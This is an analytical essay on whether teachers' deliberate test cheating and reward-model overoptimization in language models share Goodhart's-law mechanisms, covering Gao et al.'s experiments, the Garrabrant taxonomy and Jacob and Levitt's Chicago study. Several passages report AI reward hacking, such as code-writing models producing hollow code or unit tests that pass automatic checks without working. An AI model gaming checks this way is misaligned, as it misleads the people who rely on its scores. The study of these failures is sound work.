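# Deliberate gaming in organizations and overoptimization of reward models: do they share a mechanism?

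## The claim to be judged and the concepts it needs

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers on economics, academic life, ecology and machine learning have since described the same pattern wherever people or computer programs pursue a number that stands in for something harder to observe. That number, such as a test score, is the proxy, and rewards or choices depend on it. The goal is what the person or system setting the measure actually wants, such as learning.

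The name now covers very different cases, as two invented examples show. In the first, a teacher works at a school that pays its staff according to their pupils' results on a standardized test. She erases some of the wrong answers on her pupils' sheets and fills in the right ones. The scores go up but the pupils know no more than before, and she is aware of both facts. In the second, a company trains a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Its staff cannot read every answer, so they build a second program that scores answers roughly as people would, and they train the language model to score well. The second program has a slight bias towards long answers. As training continues, the answers get longer and the scores rise, but readers find the answers worse. Nobody at the company wanted this, and the procedure doesn't require the language model to have any notion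 of a score.

People cite both deliberate gaming in organizations and overoptimization of reward models as cases of Goodhart's law. The claim to be judged is the strong reading of this, that the two failures are instances of one regularity, so that evidence about schools could tell us something about language models and vice versa. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) defends a version of this claim and proposes a single mechanism, which it calls proxy failure.

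The objection is that the teacher knew what the test was for and chose to defeat it, while the language model's answers got longer because training kept favouring high scores, which were high partly because of error. On this view, the two problems have different causes and need different remedies, just as a central bank would call the police about forged banknotes and an engineer about misprinted ones.

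### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern said

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His paper, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), is about the United Kingdom's troubled experience with a new approach to monetary policy that it had adopted in 1971. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person encyclopedia entry, recounts that central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate target that was easier to manage. Each tended to pick whichever monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus certain bank deposits) had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals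 of 1973–74 would explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that in most countries the breakdown looked worst for the aggregate the bank had chosen as its target.

Goodhart meant the line as a joke, and in the entry he says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He thinks it tends to hold because of incentives. When the authorities change how they control people, the people change what they do, since they now gain by meeting the target. Goodhart considers this the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy. He adds that the authorities also have an incentive to report success once they have announced a target, so they may look away when they notice that someone is manipulating the result.

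The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier. He presented a version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell was writing about how the United States evaluated its public programmes. His examples include police departments that improved their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, by not recording some complaints, and teaching contractors in Texarkana who drilled pupils on items from the test that determined the contractors' pay. Goodhart claims only that the indicator becomes unreliable, while Campbell adds that the activity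 it was meant to track is also corrupted.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *Audit in the British University system* (1997). She was talking about examination performance, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo point out in their glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*. Machine-learning papers usually quote her sentence under Goodhart's name, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) do in the first line of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

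The difference between these wordings matters for the two cases. Goodhart and Strathern say that a relationship or a measure goes bad, but not that the goal itself suffers. The teacher's altered sheets fit that description, because the scores no longer show what the pupils know, but the pupils know as much as before. In the language-model case the answers get worse. That is a stronger result, and it does not follow from the weaker one, because a proxy can drift away from the goal while the goal is still improving. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes recent formal work that tries to separate the cases where optimizing a proxy serves the goal from those where it does harm.

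The fairest version of the claim therefore uses the weaker reading, which both cases satisfy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, similarly define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They acknowledge that nobody stated the older formulations formally, and that their own categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. Whether the teacher and the language model fall under one regularity is thus a question about a modern, generalized law, and what Goodhart meant in Sydney cannot settle it.

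### How a reward model learns, and how developers optimize against it

The scoring program in the second case is a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. To build one, developers have a language model write two answers to each of a large set of prompts, and a person marks the better answer in each pair. The developers then take another language model, add an output that produces a single number, and train it until the preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. The gap between two scores usually determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean 50% for either answer, a one-point lead means about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%.

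Only the differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every score would change nothing. The reward model learned only from the comparisons it was given, so its score for an unusual kind of answer is an extrapolation.

Developers then use the scores to get better answers, commonly in one of two ways. The simpler is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's internal parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model.

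Testing whether optimizing against a reward model helps requires measuring the true goal, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and his co-authors instead used the score of one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true goal. Such a score is called a gold reward: it stands for the true goal in an experiment and is never used directly in training. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. When they optimized against one of the smaller models, they could check the gold reward at any stage at almost no cost, and they found that it rose at first and later fell. Optimizing a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving is called overoptimization.

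Because the gold model is itself a learned reward model, the experiment shows how one reward model fails as a stand-in for another, but it cannot show how far the gold model departs from people's judgments of the same answers. The language models were also from the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old. Their age matters less here because the question is what kind of failure this is.

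We can measure how hard someone has optimized with KL divergence (named for Kullback and Leibler, the statisticians who introduced it), which is how far a trained model's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. To calculate it, we take an answer from the trained model and divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting one. We then take the logarithm of that ratio and average over many of the trained model's answers. If training changed nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. It grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the starting model would seldom have given.

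For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. If a share u of the starting model's answers to a prompt score below a given answer, keeping the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n times u to the power n − 1. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the kept answers gives the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues use this formula, which grows slowly, from about 6 for n = 1,000 to about 10 for n = 60,000. They found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence for the same effect, and they warn against using it to compare the two methods. Some changes to a model produce a large KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal.

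### Selection and incentive

The objection to the claim rests on a distinction between two ways in which a score can have effects.

In selection, the options already exist and the score only decides which of them survive. Best-of-n is a nearly pure case. The language model writes all thousand answers before the reward model scores any of them, and it would have written the same thousand under a different reward model. If the winning answer is worse than its score suggested, that is because an error in its favour helped it win.

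With an incentive, the score comes first and the agent changes its behaviour because of it. The teacher would have left the sheets alone if her pay had not depended on them.

The distinction between incentives and selection does not match the distinction between organizations and machine learning, because machine learning can involve incentives too. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models such a case. A statistician fits a prediction model to honest historical data, as a lender might to score borrowers, and publishes it. Later applicants can distort their own data at a cost, and each picks the distortion that maximizes predicted outcome minus cost. When the cost is quadratic, the best distortion of each input equals that input's weight in the model divided by a cost parameter. If the weight is 2 and the cost parameter is 4, every applicant shifts the input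 by half a unit, which raises the score by one point and leaves the real outcome unchanged. The manipulation begins only when people learn the formula. The derivation depends on agents who anticipate the score and weigh the cost of raising it, which the thousand answers in best-of-n do not do.

Selection occurs in organizations too, and it may have affected Goodhart's central banks. A bank that picks the steadiest of several monetary aggregates will partly be picking luck, since some of any good record is chance. That aggregate would then tend to fall short of its past record by more than the others, even if no bank or borrower reacted to the target. Goodhart's entry gives the incentive explanation, and he may well be right that it was the main one, but his observation alone does not distinguish incentives from selection.

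Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The language model's behaviour changes because of the score, which resembles an incentive. But the training algorithm makes the change by reinforcing whatever scored well, and the model need not represent the score or anticipate anything. One could describe the process as repeated selection, with each round drawing on answers that the last round made common. This repetition is also how training can produce answers that the starting model would almost never have written.

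The objection also conflates whether a score acts through selection or incentive with whether anyone defeats the measure knowingly. Gaming means deliberately raising a measure by an action one knows does not serve the measure's purpose. A teacher who spends extra hours on the tested topics, sincerely believing that this is good teaching, responds to an incentive but is not gaming the measure. For trained models the usual term is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want, whether or not the model represents what it is doing. This definition leaves open whether models ever raise their scores knowingly, and the objection depends on the answer. If some language models do, the contrast between choice and error no longer separates people from machines.

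### The order of work

Judging the claim first requires classifying each failure as one of the four types that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial). The name "Goodhart's law" refers to a symptom, and failures with the same symptom can have different causes. The next step is to examine both the deliberate manipulation in organizations that makes the teacher's case look special and the failures there that nobody intended. If unintended failures are also common in organizations, the objection is wrong to separate organizations from reward models by intent.

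The evidence on reward models then needs to be sorted in the same way, by finding out which types are at work in an experiment such as Gao's and whether any language model games its reward on purpose. A formal model that covers both sets of cases is worth looking for only after they are sorted, since a model loose enough to fit anything would fit these too. The last step is to decide whether a single regularity can hold across several mechanisms.

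## How to classify a proxy failure by its mechanism

The usual starting point for classifying proxy failures is *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a forum post by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished four mechanisms and illustrated each with height and skill at basketball. In the regressional case, tall people tend to be better players, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player in the league, who was only 6 feet 3 inches, so a team chosen by height alone will disappoint. The extremal case is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk. In the causal case, height is the goal and playing basketball is the proxy. Somebody who wants to grow, and who notices that basketball players are tall, may take up the sport to no effect. In the adversarial case, aspiring professionals may lie about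 their height.

A few months later Manheim and Garrabrant split the four types into subtypes and gave most of them a small formal model. In each model, a regulator, which can be a person or a program, pursues the goal but observes only the proxy. The regulator can select, by keeping only the options whose proxy exceeds a threshold, or intervene, by changing something in the system. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures, but causal failures require an intervention.

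### Regressional failure: selecting the error along with the goal

In the regressional model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed error. An option can have a high proxy value because its goal value is high or because it has a large positive error. The top options usually have some of both, so the regulator should expect their goal values to be lower than their proxy values. If the goal is also normally distributed, a short calculation gives the expected gap.

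Let the goal and the error be independent, each with a mean of zero. We write the goal as a fixed share k of the proxy plus a remainder, and choose k so that the remainder has no correlation with the proxy. The covariance of the goal with the proxy is Var(goal), because the error is independent of the goal. The variance of the proxy is Var(goal) + Var(error). The covariance of the remainder with the proxy is then Var(goal) − k × (Var(goal) + Var(error)), which is zero when k = Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)). Because all these quantities are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the proxy is. That leaves:

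expected goal = proxy × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

Suppose both variances are 1. The share is then 1/2, so a proxy of 4 predicts a goal of 2, and error accounts for the other 2. If the error variance is instead 0.25, the share is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and a proxy of 4 predicts a goal of 3.2.

In both cases the expected value of the goal keeps rising with the proxy. When the proxy is 6, the expected value is 3 for the noisier measure and 4.8 for the better one. The overestimate also grows, from 2 to 3 for the noisier measure, but a regulator who sees only the proxy should still choose the highest available value. Garrabrant made this point for the equal-variance case in an earlier version of his list, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*.

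Noise still lowers the goal value a regulator can expect. If the regulator could see the goal directly and picked the best of a thousand draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, the goal would average about 3.2 above the mean. When the regulator picks by a proxy whose noise has the same variance as the goal, the proxy averages about 4.6 and the goal about 2.3.

Statisticians call the corrected figure, such as 2 for a proxy of 4, a Bayes estimate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that using it removes the predictable disappointment but does not necessarily lead to a better choice. With normal error it cannot, because multiplying every proxy by the same share does not change the ranking. They also give a case where the ranking does change. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the proxy is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal odds. An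 option with a proxy of 9 almost certainly has a goal of −1, since the only alternative is 19. An option with a proxy of −8 almost certainly has a goal of 2, so it is the better choice despite its lower proxy.

The steady rise also depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which optimization stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As the error's tail gets heavier, selecting harder stops helping and can then do harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines such outcomes by the limit of the expected goal as the required proxy score rises. The expected goal approaches its maximum if there is no Goodhart effect and its minimum if the effect is strong. If extreme errors are common enough, error alone could therefore explain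 why a goal stops rising.

Some readers deny that regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that if taller players really are better on average all the way up, height remains a decent measure, and selecting on it doesn't make it a worse one than it was before. The formula supports this objection, since the share k is the same at a proxy of 1 as at a proxy of 4. The post suggests reserving the name for failures beyond the irreducible error of an imperfect measure.

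Manheim replied in a December 2019 comment, mostly by pointing to the joint paper, which he said drew a clearer connection between this type and "tails come apart", the effect in which the highest scorers on one measure are seldom the highest on another, even when the two measures are closely correlated. The objector had already conceded that this effect is unintuitive enough that one might sensibly include it. If the goal and the noise in the proxy have equal variances, the correlation between proxy and goal is about 0.71 over all options, but only about 0.32 among options whose proxy lies more than two standard deviations above the mean. The regression line is the same in both cases, but the proxy is much less useful for ranking the options above that cutoff. Whether the relationship has "collapsed" therefore depends on whether the word refers to the regression line or to the proxy's usefulness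 for ranking.

The objection is right that finding a regressional shortfall in both schools and language models would show very little, because every imperfect measure has one, even if nobody has reacted to the measure. The type is more useful as a baseline for judging whether a shortfall is larger than the formula predicts and so needs further explanation.

### Extremal failure: leaving the range where the proxy worked

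Model insufficiency is one of two forms of extremal failure. A single relationship holds throughout, but the proxy is a simplified version of it that is accurate only in the region used to fit it. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as the goal plus an error that depends on the state of the system. In their example, an analyst approximates a curve with too few terms because the missing ones are small in the observed data.

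A made-up example of a farmer's trial shows how that goes wrong. The true gain in yield from x doses of fertilizer is 10x − x², but the farmer has tried only zero and two doses, which gained 0 and 16. She draws a straight line through these points and predicts a gain of 8x. At one dose, the line is off by only 1. At five doses, it predicts 40, but the true gain is 25, the maximum. At ten doses, it predicts 80, but the true gain is zero.

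In a change of regime, the proxy is right in the ordinary region, but a different rule applies beyond some boundary. In the model, the goal equals the proxy plus x up to a threshold a, and the proxy plus y above it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Somebody who predicts storm damage from its readings will do well in ordinary weather and badly in the worst storms. The remedy is different from the farmer's. She could have found the bend in her curve by collecting more precise data between zero and two doses, but no amount of data from ordinary weather would expose the fault in the gauge.

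Extremal failure can happen without a faulty measure. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables, but only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. Suppose we sample points and keep the one with the largest proxy value. At first, taking more samples improves both the proxy and the goal. With enough samples, though, the chosen point approaches the place on the circle where the proxy is largest and the goal is zero, because the limit on possible points now determines the outcome instead of the correlation.

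Weak optimization may give no warning of failures that appear under stronger optimization. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional failure with interpolation and extremal failure with extrapolation, and they stress that an optimizer may behave quite differently once it is strong enough to leave the familiar range. One response is quantilization, which means picking at random from the top fraction of a set of options that one already trusts on average, instead of taking the best one. If the average error in that set is at most 0.1 and one picks from the top tenth, the expected overestimate is at most 0.1/0.1 = 1, because in the worst case all the error is in that tenth. Picking from the top hundredth raises the limit to 10.

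*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), Kai Fronsdal's project for a Stanford class, offers a way to distinguish regressional from extremal failure while a model trains. It compares the direction of parameter change that would raise the proxy fastest with the direction that would raise the goal fastest. Any angle between the two means some regressional loss. If the angle exceeds 90 degrees, a small step in the proxy's direction lowers the goal, and Fronsdal classes a stretch of training in which this happens as extremal. He trained a small neural network on ten noisy data points, with its fit to those points as the proxy and its fit to fresh data as the goal. The fit to fresh data improved for ten passes through the training set, then worsened as the angle passed 90 degrees. Developers can calculate the angle only where they can measure the goal, which in practice means in experiments.

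### Causal failure: raising the proxy by a route that misses the goal

Causal failure requires somebody to act on the system, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to act.

A shared-cause intervention changes something that drives both the proxy and the goal. In the model, the regulator sets the shared cause X to its maximum, so any remaining relationship between proxy and goal comes only from their separate error terms. The accompanying example is two correlated school tests. If a teacher trains her pupils in general test-taking, scores on both tests may rise. But test-taking skill, which made the same pupils do well on both, now varies less among them, so a score on one test is a poorer guide to the other. The goal may well have improved.

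An intermediary intervention acts on a link in the chain from the goal to the proxy. Once the regulator sets that link to a value it has chosen, the proxy no longer depends on the goal. Metric manipulation changes only the proxy, as when a teacher alters the recorded grades. The invented teacher who corrected her pupils' answer sheets is closer to the intermediary case, because the answers come between what the pupils know and the score they receive. The pupils learn nothing in either case, and the label depends on how many steps the diagram includes.

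A causal failure requires the regulator to intervene, not just to be wrong about causes. Suppose a regulator believes that the proxy leads directly to the goal, when in fact a third factor produces both. If the regulator only selects, this mistake makes a regressional or extremal failure worse but does not produce a causal one. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* gives an example of a causal failure involving birds that eat crops. Removing them looks like a simple way to protect the harvest, but the birds also eat other pests, so the removal itself changes what happens to the crops.

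Garrabrant's test for causal failure follows from this. The failure disappears if one only samples cases that happen to have a high proxy value and does nothing to raise it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, carrying an umbrella will not make it rain, but choosing a day when many people carry umbrellas is a good way to find rain. Best-of-n only samples, so any failure in that step is regressional or extremal. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so the test does not rule out causal failure there.

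Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal type. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives one involving AI that writes software. Good code usually comes with unit tests, small checks that each part works, because careful developers write both. A language model told to add unit tests can produce tests that pass without the care that normally accompanies them.

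### Adversarial failure: who breaks the link

The fourth type involves a second agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant again describe two main cases, which differ in whether the regulator has given the agent a reason to care about the proxy.

In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a different goal from the regulator, and it acts knowing that the regulator will later select on the proxy. In the formal version, the proxy is the regulator's goal plus some term X, and the agent favours options for which its own goal multiplied by X is high. If X averages zero, this rule has no correlation with the agent's goal over all the options, because a high product goes with a high value of that goal where X is positive and a low value where X is negative. But the regulator then keeps only options with a high proxy, and most of those have a positive X. Among the options it keeps,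 the ones the agent favoured therefore serve the agent's goal.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives electricity markets as a real example. Some power grids set production and prices using a calculation whose criteria are public. The owner of a power plant or power line can time its maintenance to shift prices in its favour, as Enron legally did.

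In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the agent's motive to game the proxy. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The model adds the regulator's proxy to the agent's existing goals. The agent then finds and increases a cause of the proxy that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant, in this case breeding.

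Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the incentive by selecting among cases without changing any of them, but they give no example. One would be a surgeon who is paid according to her patients' survival rate and accepts only patients who are likely to survive anyway. She raises the rate without treating anyone differently or altering the records. She is selecting on patients' prior chances of survival, which are a source of error when the rate is used to measure her skill.

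These examples show that the adversarial type does not belong in the same list as the others. Regressional, extremal and causal failures are ways for the link between proxy and goal to break, whereas "adversarial" identifies who broke it. That agent still has to use one of the other three ways. The cobra breeders manipulated the metric, and the surgeon made a regressional error worse. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the other agents produce effects "following any of the earlier paradigms". In a footnote, they explain that their example of causal failure, a teacher who changes grades, assumes that she is the regulator. Oddly, they treat the same act as a different case if she is an agent working under somebody else's measure.

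Later revisions of the list have tended to drop adversarial failure as a separate type. Fronsdal explicitly removes it because an adversary can exploit any of the other types, and he separates mechanisms from the processes that bring them about, which are either naive or adversarial. Manheim's 2018 paper lists only regressional failure, the two extremal forms and causal failure as ways a single optimizer can go wrong. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, starts from causal diagrams and sorts failures by which part of the diagram somebody got wrong: the arrows, the functions attached to them, or the distribution of chance factors. A second dimension gives the reason for the mistake. One such reason is that an opponent who optimizes against the regulator has made a previously correct diagram outdated.

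*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* makes one other main complaint, that the "adversarial" category is far broader than the others and needs dividing. It suggests several subdivisions for cases in which someone delegates a task to an agent and sets its incentives badly. In one example, a program was learning to move around a room, and leaving the room ended the session. Negative reward was plentiful, positive reward was hard to get, and the designer had set no penalty for leaving, so the program learned to walk out immediately.

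Manheim largely accepted the criticism. He replied that he and Garrabrant had always described the adversarial type as less clear than the others, and that he had tried to do the missing work in his own paper. Its main claim, in his summary, is that all failures involving several agents "are actually single agent failure modes", caused by misaligned goals or a lack of coordination. The paper sorts them into five groups. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system past a point that none of them would reach alone. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, like researchers who spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done. In the other three, an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model, feeds it false or filtered information such as fake reviews, or tampers directly with the system it runs on. In *Some Possible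 Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim says he intended the five groups to cover every case and not to overlap, but isn't sure that either is true.

Accidental steering matters most for the comparison between people and machines because it involves many agents and no bad faith. In one of Manheim's models, the goal equals a constant plus the agents' combined effort up to a threshold, and the constant minus that effort beyond it. Suppose the constant is 20, the threshold is 10, and each agent is a fishing fleet that takes 3 units. Three fleets produce 20 + 9 = 29. A fourth brings the total catch to 12, the stock collapses, and the outcome is 20 − 12 = 8. Each fleet sees only its own waters and does what has always worked. Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure neither requires malice nor rules it out, so the presence of other agents doesn't show whether anyone gamed the measure.

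### Two questions for every case

If the adversarial type mixes up how the link between proxy and goal breaks with who breaks it, we can fix this by asking separately how the link broke and whether anyone broke it knowingly, as gaming requires. The answers vary independently, as the table shows with one case for each combination.

| How the link broke | Nobody did it knowingly | Somebody did it knowingly |
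| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | A central bank adopts the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, part of which was luck | A surgeon paid by survival rate accepts only patients who would survive anyway |
| Extremal | A farmer extrapolates from two doses of fertilizer to ten | A broker searches for the rare kind of borrower whom a lender's formula overrates, and sends the lender those |
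| Causal | Officials have crop-eating birds killed, and the pests that the birds ate multiply | A teacher fills in the right answers on her pupils' sheets |

Published labels are not a reliable guide to a failure's mechanism, because papers use them differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* defines regressional failure as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, which is close to what Garrabrant calls extremal. It also classes as extremal 2,243 runs in which programs wrote hollow code that satisfied an automatic checker. Those runs could equally be called causal, since the programs raised the proxy without producing working code. Observable signs are a safer basis for classification.

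A regressional failure leaves the ordinary relationship between proxy and goal intact. The goal falls short by about the proportion you would predict from unselected cases, and a second measurement with independent error shows that the first was partly luck. If the best of fifty job applicants scores 90 on a test and 82 on a second version a week later, noise alone could explain the drop.

An extremal failure depends on how hard someone optimizes. Moderate selection on the proxy helps, but stronger selection helps less or does harm, and the highest-scoring options look unlike those on which anyone checked the proxy. Returning to more ordinary options restores the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Heavy-tailed error can make the gains rise and level off in a similar way, so identifying an extremal failure also requires checking whether the proxy's errors are systematically different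 among the unusual options.

Comparing cases where the proxy was already high with cases where someone raised it helps identify a causal failure. If pupils know the material at schools that always had high scores, but not at schools whose scores rose after a bonus scheme, the scheme probably raised scores by some means other than improving what pupils know.

Establishing that someone acted knowingly takes two further steps. The first is to show that the agent knew how the regulator would use the measure. A change in behaviour when the measure is announced or becomes secret is evidence of this, and Garrabrant mentions keeping measures secret as a defence against human adversaries. But such a change shows only that the agent responded to an incentive, which is not yet gaming. The second step is to show that the agent knew the action did not serve the goal. Good evidence includes concealment,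 admissions, and actions that have no plausible use apart from their effect on the score. For example, if a programmer paid by the number of lines writes a script that generates thousands of lines of code that do nothing, the script is strong evidence even without an admission.

Finding no evidence of deliberate manipulation doesn't rule it out. Demski and Garrabrant expect the four types of failure to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization gets stronger, though they offer this as a rule of thumb and don't test it. They put adversarial failure last partly because an adversary would wait until testing is over to start manipulating. They also warn that a search through a large enough space of strategies will find some adversarial ones. The person running the search may then be unaware of the manipulation while the agent it found is aware of it,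 so knowledge has to be assessed separately for each agent.

By these signs the invented teacher is an easy case, because she knowingly intervened between her pupils' knowledge and their scores. The company's language model, whose answers grew longer as its scores rose, is harder to classify, even assuming nobody acted knowingly. If the reward model's errors are the same for long and short answers, and training has merely favoured answers the reward model happened to overrate, the failure is regressional. If the answers have become longer than any that people compared when the reward model was built, it is extremal. It could also be causal, if long answers used to be better because thorough writers needed the space, and the language model has learned to add length without being thorough. The description fits all three, and telling them apart requires measuring the goal at different strengths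 of optimization.

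## How to recognize deliberate gaming by teachers and managers

People who game a measure have good reason to hide what they knew, so economists who study schools, public agencies and sales teams have relied mostly on records such as test answers, reporting dates and prices. They look for patterns that honest work would be unlikely to produce.

### Altered answers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the Chicago public schools for teachers and administrators who had raised their pupils' scores by cheating. They had third to seventh graders' answers to each question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics, for more than 40,000 classroom-years from 1993 to 2000. They never saw the answer sheets, so they could not look for erasures as earlier investigators had.

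Their method combines two traces that cheating tends to leave. One is a jump in scores that disappears a year later. Cheating adds points without adding knowledge, so the same pupils should gain unusually little the next year, unless their next teacher cheats as well. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class by its average gain in a subject, and again by the same pupils' gain the following year. Ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest. They then calculated:

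fluctuation score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If an excellent teacher takes a class to 0.95 and the pupils make an ordinary gain the next year, ranking 0.50, the class scores 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15. A class that ranks 0.50 in both years scores 0.5.

A lucky test day could also make scores jump and then fall, so Jacob and Levitt also looked for odd patterns in the answers themselves. The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to change the same run of answers for many pupils. They therefore searched each class for the block of identical consecutive answers that was least likely to arise by chance, given the answers of similar pupils elsewhere. A whole weak class that gets the last five hard questions right is more suspicious than ten strong pupils who all get the first five easy ones right. They also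 measured how alike the answers in a class were overall, whether the likeness was concentrated in certain questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

The innocent causes of the two traces are mostly different. Luck raises a class's scores without making its answers identical, and a teacher who dwells on fractions makes answers more alike without wiping out next year's gain. The two traces should therefore be only weakly related among honest classes. The share of classes with extreme score swings rose only slightly up to about the 75th percentile of suspicious answers, then rose sharply near the top. Jacob and Levitt extended the gentle slope to the top of the range and counted the excess above it as cheating. For example, if the slope predicted extreme swings in 7% of the most suspicious classes and 30% had them, the estimated cheating rate among those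 classes would be 23%.

This gave cheating rates of 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, depending on where they set the cutoffs, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests that pupils took each year. The estimate assumes that the weak relationship in honest classes stays the same at the extremes, which nobody can observe. Jacob and Levitt therefore tested the method for false alarms. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, it found no cheating. When they simulated a gifted teacher who raised half the class by six questions, mostly the easier ones that the pupils had been missing, it flagged her 2% of the time. It caught a crude cheater with the same gains more than half the time. It missed most mild cheating, catching only 4% of cases with three changed answers for a quarter of the class, so the true rate is probably higher than the estimate.

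The best check came in spring 2002, when the school system let them retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the regular test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. They had sorted the classrooms beforehand. The table shows average gains since spring 2001, in the test's standard score units.

| Classrooms | Reading, regular test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, regular test | Mathematics, retest |
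| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average classroom in the city gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in mathematics on the regular test. When retested within weeks, the most suspicious classes lost more than half of their reading gain, while the classes of apparently good teachers kept theirs. Pupils may try less hard on a retest, but that can explain little of the drop, because the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points. The groups were small, with 16 to 39 classrooms for each subject, but the differences between them were large.

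This evidence shows that somebody cheated, but not whether they did it because of how the city used the scores. Chicago's change of policy in 1996 offered a way to test that. The city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, 71 elementary schools went on probation in 1996–97, and staff there were extremely worried about their jobs. Jacob and Levitt found that the two policies raised the rate of cheating by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points in classes one standard deviation below average, against a baseline of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, which had little to fear, showed no significant change.

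Classes that mixed two grades were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating, presumably because the two grades took different tests and a teacher who cheated would have needed two sets of answers. Within the suspect classes, teachers altered fewer answers for pupils whose scores the city left out of its official results. Teachers who did this knew which scores counted, and must also have known that correcting an answer teaches the pupil nothing, so this was deliberate gaming.

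Jacob and Levitt could not tell whether the teacher, the principal or the school's test coordinator had cheated in a given classroom. They also could not tell whether that person had altered answer sheets, read answers aloud or obtained questions in advance. A class was more likely to have cheated on a subject if other classes in its school had, which suggests that one person sometimes cheated for several classes. The statistics show that deliberate manipulation was common, and the city used the retests to begin disciplinary action against particular staff.

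### Gains that do not carry over to another test

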